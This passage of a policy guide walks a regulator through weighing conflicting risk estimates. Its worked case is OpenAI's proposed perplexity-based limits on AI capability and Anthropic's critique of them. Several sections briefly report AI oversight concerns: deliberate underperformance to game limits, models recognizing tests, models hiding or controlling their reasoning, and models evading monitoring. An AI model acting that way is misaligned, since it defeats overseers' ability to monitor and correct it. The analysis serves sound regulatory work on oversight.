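Waiting for more evidence also has risks. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that complete information may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective, and that when risks spread exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies. If the number of agents able to break into a hospital doubled every six months, a two-year wait would multiply it by 16. Early choices can also persist whether or not a government makes them. Bommasani and colleagues draw that lesson from the internet, whose original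 technical design lasted even as new risks emerged. The risk of early choices becoming entrenched is therefore a better argument for making rules easy to change than for having no rules.

### Finding the crossover before arguing about weights

Suppose the network test would cost the industry $40 million a year and would prevent an intrusion that causes $1 billion in damage. The test pays for itself if the yearly probability of that intrusion is above 4 percent ($40 million divided by $1 billion). The developers' evidence suggests 1 percent, and outside evidence suggests 10 percent.

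If the official gives the developers' figure a weight of w and the outside figure the rest, the combined estimate in percent is:

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10 − 9w

This falls below 4 only when w is more than two-thirds. Colleagues who disagree about whether developers deserve a weight of 20 or 50 percent can stop arguing, because the test pays either way. They need to settle the weight only if someone makes a serious case for going above two-thirds. In general:

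crossover weight = (outside estimate − break-even) / (outside estimate − firm's estimate)

The official should work out this figure before discussing anyone's credibility, and then see how it moves when other assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability | The test stops paying if the developers' weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 67% |
| The test costs half as much | 2% | 89% |
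| The test prevents only half of the expected damage | 8% | 22% |
| Human hackers would cause 3 of the outsiders' 10 points anyway | 4% | 50% |
| The test costs $5 million a year | 0.5% | Never; it pays at any weight |
| The test costs $120 million a year | 12% | It doesn't pay at any weight |

The fourth row counts only marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already faced, as Bommasani and colleagues advise. The third row shows that doubt about whether the test works can matter more than doubt about whether developers are honest, so an official who has spent weeks on the 1 percent figure may have been studying the wrong number.

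*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends a similar check. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. The same action is justified under every possibility in the last two rows but not in the first row, and the paper warns against simply choosing the most convenient interpretation.

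The official also has to say what a weight means. If a weight is the probability that a source is right, the simple average is correct, and equal weights give 5.5 percent. Forecasters sometimes average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 3.2 percent at equal weights and moves the crossover to 41 percent. Two colleagues could therefore both say "half and half" and reach opposite decisions. Asking each of them how likely the developers' figure is to be right avoids the problem.

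Some measures are worth taking whichever figure is right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better network security protects hospitals from human hackers as well as AI agents, so spending on it may be worthwhile even if the developers' 1 percent figure is correct.

### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

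*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden of proof as the rule that determines which side bears the consequences when a fact stays unproven. When evidence is thin, a safety requirement therefore applies if developers bear the burden, but not if the agency does.

If the agency bears the burden of proof, it should have to show that a test's expected benefit exceeds its cost. If it instead had to show that a disaster is more likely than not, it would need a probability above 50 percent to justify a test that is worth its cost at 4 percent. Having to show that the test is more likely than not to be worth its cost is better, but still too strict. If there is a 60 percent chance that the developers' figure is right, the test probably isn't worth its cost. Yet the combined estimate of the probability of disaster is 4.6 percent, so on average the test saves $6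 million a year more than it costs.

The agency may also be unable to meet its burden of proof because the developer has the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds the same problem in lawsuits over AI, where people who challenge a system often lose before trial because they need evidence to obtain the company's records, and that evidence is in the records.

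Many researchers would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who know more about their models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several such proposals and proves a theorem about when they can work, which implies that they can't work for some rules. Nobody can yet prove that a model won't cause a particular harm, so requiring developers to prove safety could amount to a ban.

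Some legal systems separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge, and an AI regulator could do the same. Developers would have to produce the test logs and invoices that only they hold, and the agency would have to show that the requirement is worth its cost. If a developer produced nothing, the agency could use its own estimate.

### Thresholds meant to be temporary

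When the evidence can't show where a threshold belongs, the official can set a provisional one and plan to move it. The EU's AI Act provides for updates to its 10²⁵ figure as technology develops, but until someone makes the update, the fixed number covers more developers every year. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that uses a tenth as much computing as the leader will cross any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader does.

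A formula could move the threshold, for example by always covering the 15 models with the most training compute. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it suits only some rules. As training becomes more efficient, a model outside the top 15 may be as good at breaking into networks as the models that worried the official two years earlier. For the network test, the regulator would do better to use training compute as a simple first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, and then use a short test of hacking ability to decide which models need the full test.

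Developers should not be the only judges of whether a safety requirement applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide this for themselves, and as a result hardly any complied.

Moving a threshold also disrupts developers' plans. Erben and colleagues describe a developer that designs a training run to fall outside the definition, only for the regulator to change the definition before the model is released. The regulator could apply each change only to runs that start after it gives notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions softening a crude threshold by letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions. Exemptions would spare harmless models caught by accident, but would also give every developer a reason to lobby those officials.

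### Review dates that nobody keeps

A review date makes the agency check later whether its guess was right. In Britain, a 2015 law requires new business regulations to include a review clause or a statement of why one is not appropriate, according to the government's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2025). Departments normally have to complete the review within five years.

Departments often don't complete required reviews on time. RPC's *is regulation working as intended* (2021) reports that they completed 72 percent on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40 percent in the following two years, partly because of COVID-19. According to RPC's *progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026), the energy department promised to clear its overdue reviews by autumn 2025, then by April 2026, and missed both deadlines. It had completed one review since December. Without reviews, departments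 lack the evidence to correct past mistakes (RPC, 2025).

The think tank SMF notes that British departments face no penalty for skipping a review and often have political reasons to skip one, since it may expose a mistake. Australian departments, which can expect public embarrassment if they are late, complete nearly all reviews on time.

Five years is also far too long for a rule about AI. A yearly review would suit the network test better, provided the regulation names the official responsible and the data developers must supply.

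A stronger option is a sunset clause, under which the requirement lapses unless the agency renews it. The agency then can't ignore the review date, but developers gain a reason to withhold data and wait. What happens after a missed review should depend on which mistake costs more. Keeping the test wastes $30 million a year if the developers' estimate of 1 percent is right, while losing it costs $60 million a year if the outsiders' estimate of 10 percent is right. With the two estimates equally likely, the requirement should stay in force until someone completes the review.

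### Triggers that tighten or relax a rule

The agency can announce in advance which finding will change the rule, rather than wait for a date. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent may still agree on what to do if a model breaks into a well-defended network.

The wording of a trigger needs as much testing as the rule itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one for a company whose models start to improve unusually fast. The rate of improvement is the gain in capability from one frontier model to the next, divided by the time between them. The trigger applies if this rate is at least five times a baseline and the two models are at least three months apart. But a company that released a model every two months would never meet the second condition, however fast its models improved. The paper closes this gap by comparing each model with an earlier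 one from at least three months before.

A few years without a disaster are a poor reason to relax a rule. If the network test works, there will be no disaster whichever estimate was right, so those years provide no evidence about the risk without the test. Even with no test in force, three years without a disaster would have a 97 percent chance at the developers' estimate and a 73 percent chance at the outsiders'. An official who began by weighting the two estimates equally would then raise the developers' weight only to 57 percent, still below the two-thirds crossover. It would take eight years without a disaster to pass it.

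Test results are better triggers because they arrive sooner. The agency could require a harder test network once most new models break into the current one. It could exempt a class of small models after independent testers have repeatedly failed to make them break into an easier network. The agency should fix the number of attempts in advance, and the testers should report every attempt.

### Paying for one more study

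A study is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. An official who gives the two estimates equal weight would adopt the network test and expect a net benefit of $15 million a year. If a perfect study showed which estimate is right, the official would drop the test and gain nothing half the time, and keep it and gain $60 million a year the other half, for an average of $30 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $15 million a year, which is the most any real study of this question could be worth.

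Suppose the study identifies the right estimate 80 percent of the time. If it supports the developers, the combined estimate falls to 2.8 percent and the official drops the test. If it supports the outsiders, the estimate rises to 8.2 percent and the test brings a net $42 million. The average of the two outcomes is $21 million, so the study adds $6 million a year. A study that is right only 60 percent of the time adds nothing, because even if it supports the developers, the estimate falls only to 4.6 percent and the official still adopts the test. A study is useful here only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, the same figure as the crossover weight.

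A study can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's validation but far worse in hospitals. The official should ask whether a new study would measure intrusions into real networks or only into another simulated network.

Delaying the rule for a year to finish the study also gives up an expected $15 million. At $6 million a year, the 80 percent study would take two and a half years to make up that loss, and by then the models would have changed. It is usually better to adopt the requirement while the study runs. Waiting makes more sense when most of the cost is upfront and unrecoverable, as it would be if every developer had to build a secure test facility before its first test.

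Companies that oppose a rule can always ask for more research, as tobacco companies did. The agency can tell a useful request from an attempt to delay by asking the company to state, before the study begins, which result would lead it to accept the requirement. The agency should also state in advance which result would lead it to drop the requirement, and set a date after which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

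## A worked case: a proposed limit on how fast AI capabilities grow

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much heavier requirement than the network test. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether the developer can still monitor its models. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations.

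The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

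Suppose Congress told the Commerce official to turn OpenAI's proposal into a rule. The simplest version would forbid developers from training a model below a certain perplexity until they had shown they could monitor it.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the four tokens that came next in a text. Multiplying these and taking the fourth root gives an average of 0.366. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or 2.73, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.73 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, for a perplexity of 2.17.

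Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.00 for the first model and 0.78 for the second. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

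These figures describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer's software rewards good results. This stage can make a model much more useful without changing its pretraining loss.

Average loss per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one divides the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 30, their average losses are 0.75 and 1.00. Mint's *Explained* therefore advises comparing models only on the same text, divided into tokens the same way. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would give both models the same score.

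### What the two companies could gain or lose

A limit might stop OpenAI's next model, but it might also keep OpenAI from losing customers to less careful rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion article, observes that by the companies' own account, slowing down loses them business only when they do it alone.

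The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year. A company in that position might welcome a slower race. But four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion, and it may need better models to pay for them. Four subscribers also sued OpenAI, Anthropic and two other developers in September, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. The lawsuit gives the companies a reason to prefer a government limit to one they agree on among themselves.

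Anthropic's stake in a limit on loss depends on whether its models reach a given ability at a lower or higher loss than OpenAI's. If the loss is lower, the limit would stop Anthropic first, and it would have a reason to criticize the measure. If it is higher, the limit would favour Anthropic, and its criticism would go against its own interest. Outsiders don't know which is true, and they can't tell from the published curves. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

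Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced a delay in training its next model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. A listed company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so it is less likely to invent a figure, but it can still choose which true figures to publish.

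### Does loss miss what matters?

Kaplan's strongest evidence combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes results from many benchmarks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

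OpenAI's essay lists the same weakness, so the official doesn't have to take Anthropic's word for it. Pachocki writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that time must have come from something other than lower loss.

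Public benchmarks support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures, a coding test with tight restrictions, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that two benchmark indices can both show acceleration because they share a measurement flaw. The official should therefore count Epoch's results as one modest piece of evidence.

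Loss could still give an early warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

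Cotra and Denain work at METR, but their analysis does not verify OpenAI's data. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot check them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Microsoft has shown that another company can at least repeat the measurement. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. The experiment is useful, although Microsoft's support for the measure is not independent because it has invested heavily in OpenAI.

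### Gaming the limit, and the risk of moving the work elsewhere

Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's objection that a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the figure without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, dividing the earlier passage into 25 longer tokens would raise the average loss to 1.20, even if the model predicted the passage just as well.

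Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could game these too, by deliberately making a model perform badly. Customers would probably notice if a product became worse, but nobody outside the company would notice if an internal model did. The rest of Kaplan's proposal therefore depends on placing outside auditors inside developers.

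Kaplan also predicts that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and acknowledges evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The official should believe this admission about Anthropic's own training, but it does not show what other developers would do under a limit.

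IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Anthropic's further finding that its models' scores on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This could mean larger pretrained models are safer, but the finding covers only four models from one company. Kaplan cautions that it is also harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognizing tests.

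Both companies give evidence that more capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI has found this in its own models. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and discloses that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. These statements help both companies' case for some kind of limit, but they also make the companies' own products look less safe.

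### The completed evidence table

Another disclosure affects which developers a rule would cover. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the company's Sam McCandlish revealed. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Disclosing the figure goes against Anthropic's interest, although investors may like to hear that it trains models cheaply.

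The grades below follow the approach taken from merger control.

| Claim | Source and form | What the source gains | What the source risks | Grade | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss brings new abilities | OpenAI; essay with chosen examples | Support for its measure | A limit on its next model | Medium for past models, low for the forecast | Only with access to pretrained models |
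| Loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026 | Cotra and Denain; analysis of OpenAI's figures | Publicity for OpenAI's progress | Rivals learn OpenAI's position | Medium | No |
| Loss misses gains from later training | Kaplan; loss figures and internal scores | Perhaps escape from a strict limit | Perhaps loss of a favourable limit | Medium | Largely, with public benchmarks |
| The same claim | OpenAI; concession | A reputation for candour | A weaker case for its measure | High | As above |
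| Developers can worsen loss cheaply | 凤凰网; Kaplan's argument | As for Kaplan above | As for Kaplan above | Low until someone tests it | Yes, with small open models |
| A limit would push developers to riskier training | 凤凰网; Kaplan's prediction and an admission | As for Kaplan above | Exposure of faults in Anthropic's training | Low for the prediction, high for the faults | No |
| More capable models are harder to monitor | OpenAI and IT之家; admissions | Support for limits on everyone | Doubts about its own products | High | Partly, on released models |
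| Most 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations | IT之家; an executive's disclosure | A reputation for efficiency | A lower threshold | Medium | Only roughly |
| The September pause cost OpenAI business | OpenAI; announcement | Rules that also slow its rivals | Little | Low | Partly, by asking customers |

### Which records to request

A public laboratory could test the gaming claim within weeks by training small models in several ways and checking whether any method raised their loss without lowering their test scores. It could also compare the benchmark scores of released models without asking their developers. But it couldn't measure the pretraining loss of most leading models, because developers usually sell access only to the finished version.

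The official should therefore ask each developer to measure every pretrained model on the same text and report the loss per byte. The agency should choose text that no developer could have used in training, and keep it secret until the measurement. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, so the official should also ask how many others it trained and why it left them out.

To judge how much capability growth loss fails to measure, the official needs each model's test scores before and after reinforcement learning and the computing power used in each stage. Fault reports for Anthropic's practice environments would show which flaws led to incidents. METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is also useful. A commentator quoted by thezvi suspects the full version of that assessment includes loss figures.

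The companies' claims about the pauses need supporting records too. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and the new date of its next training run. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before the announcement, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Computing schedules from September and October would be better evidence for both companies, because they would show what the machines were doing, though not how many customers OpenAI lost.

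Developers have answered such requests before. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" during METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

### Which claims could change the design

The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, and the official's colleagues should replace them with their own. The calculation uses the same odds arithmetic as the one for Developer A's letter.

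| Claim | Evidence | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss misses large gains | Anthropic's objection alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Loss misses large gains | OpenAI's concession alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Loss misses large gains | Epoch's index, added to the concession | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
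| Developers can worsen loss cheaply | Anthropic's objection | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A limit would push developers to riskier training | Anthropic's prediction | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| More capable models are harder to monitor | Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Suppose the official would reject a limit based only on loss if it were more likely than not to miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's concession is enough to meet that threshold without evidence from Anthropic or Epoch, though Anthropic's objection alone is not. The official can therefore reject the simplest version of the rule without deciding how far to trust Anthropic. OpenAI would have little ground for complaint, since it proposed using perplexity with other evaluations.

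The prediction about riskier training matters only if the limit ignores reinforcement learning. If the limit applies to what a model can do after all its training, a developer can't avoid the limit by moving work from one training stage to the other. The official can then stop arguing about this prediction, as in the crossover calculation.

The gaming claim matters less if developers only have to report loss, because a high figure would gain them little unless loss decides whether they may continue. The official could require reporting now and wait for the laboratory's result before setting any limit.

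The claim about monitoring could change the design most. If developers could monitor more capable models just as well as older ones, the case for a limit would be much weaker. A probability of 0.83 that the claim is true gives the official good reason to require tests of monitoring now. But nobody has shown at what level of capability monitoring fails, and OpenAI's proposal contains no number for it, so the evidence does not yet support a particular limit.

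Waiting long for that number would be dangerous if loss keeps falling at this year's rate. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the company could reach 0.70 sooner than the calculated five months. A yearly review would suit the network test but is too slow here.

### Why the agency should write down its reasons

US agencies must publish a concise statement of the basis and purpose of a new rule. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, courts judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't offer new ones later. A court struck down the FTC's expanded merger form partly because the agency's reasons were too vague.

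Developers need the statement so that they can find mistakes and learn which records would change the result. If the agency says only that it "considered industry comments", a developer can't tell whether the agency rejected its figure because the developer has a stake in the outcome, because an invoice was missing or because the arithmetic was wrong. Critics also need it to check whether the agency accepted a developer's claim too easily.

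Confidential evidence makes this harder. The agency can't publish a developer's loss figures for unreleased models, but it can say what kind of record it used and which finding depended on it. It can show each developer the passages about that developer and give the full version to a court under seal. If a finding depends entirely on confidential records, the agency should say so.

The model statement below is imaginary, and so are its confidential records, deadlines and test figures.

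> The Department will not limit pretraining loss. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report the loss of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, measured on text that the Department supplies. Before using a finished model in their own research, they must let an outside evaluator test whether it can evade their monitoring. We relied mainly on OpenAI's concession that its proposed measure leaves out advances made after pretraining, which Epoch AI's public index modestly supported. We also relied on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that more capable models are harder to monitor, because these statements reflect badly on their own products. We chose 10²⁵ operations partly because Anthropic disclosed that a higher threshold would miss most of its 2026 models. We gave little weight to Anthropic's prediction that a limit on loss would push developers towards riskier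 training, because nobody has tested it and we could not tell whether Anthropic would gain or lose from such a limit. Our decision would be the same if the prediction were correct. We also gave little weight to OpenAI's statement that its September pause was costly, because it supplied no figures. We used its forecast of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 only to set the date of our review. Three developers let our reviewer read confidential loss records for 31 models at their offices. We used these records only to find that models with lower loss were often less capable after all training. Without them we would have reached the same decision with less confidence. Each developer saw the passages about its own models and had 21 days to reply, and one corrected two figures. We will review this decision within four months. We will propose a limit sooner if any model evades its developer's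 monitoring in more than five of 100 attempts. We will reconsider a limit on loss if loss on our text correctly predicts the more capable of two finished models in at least nine of every ten pairs. We will propose ending the monitoring test if evaluators make 1,000 attempts on each of ten new models, report every attempt, and find no successful evasion.
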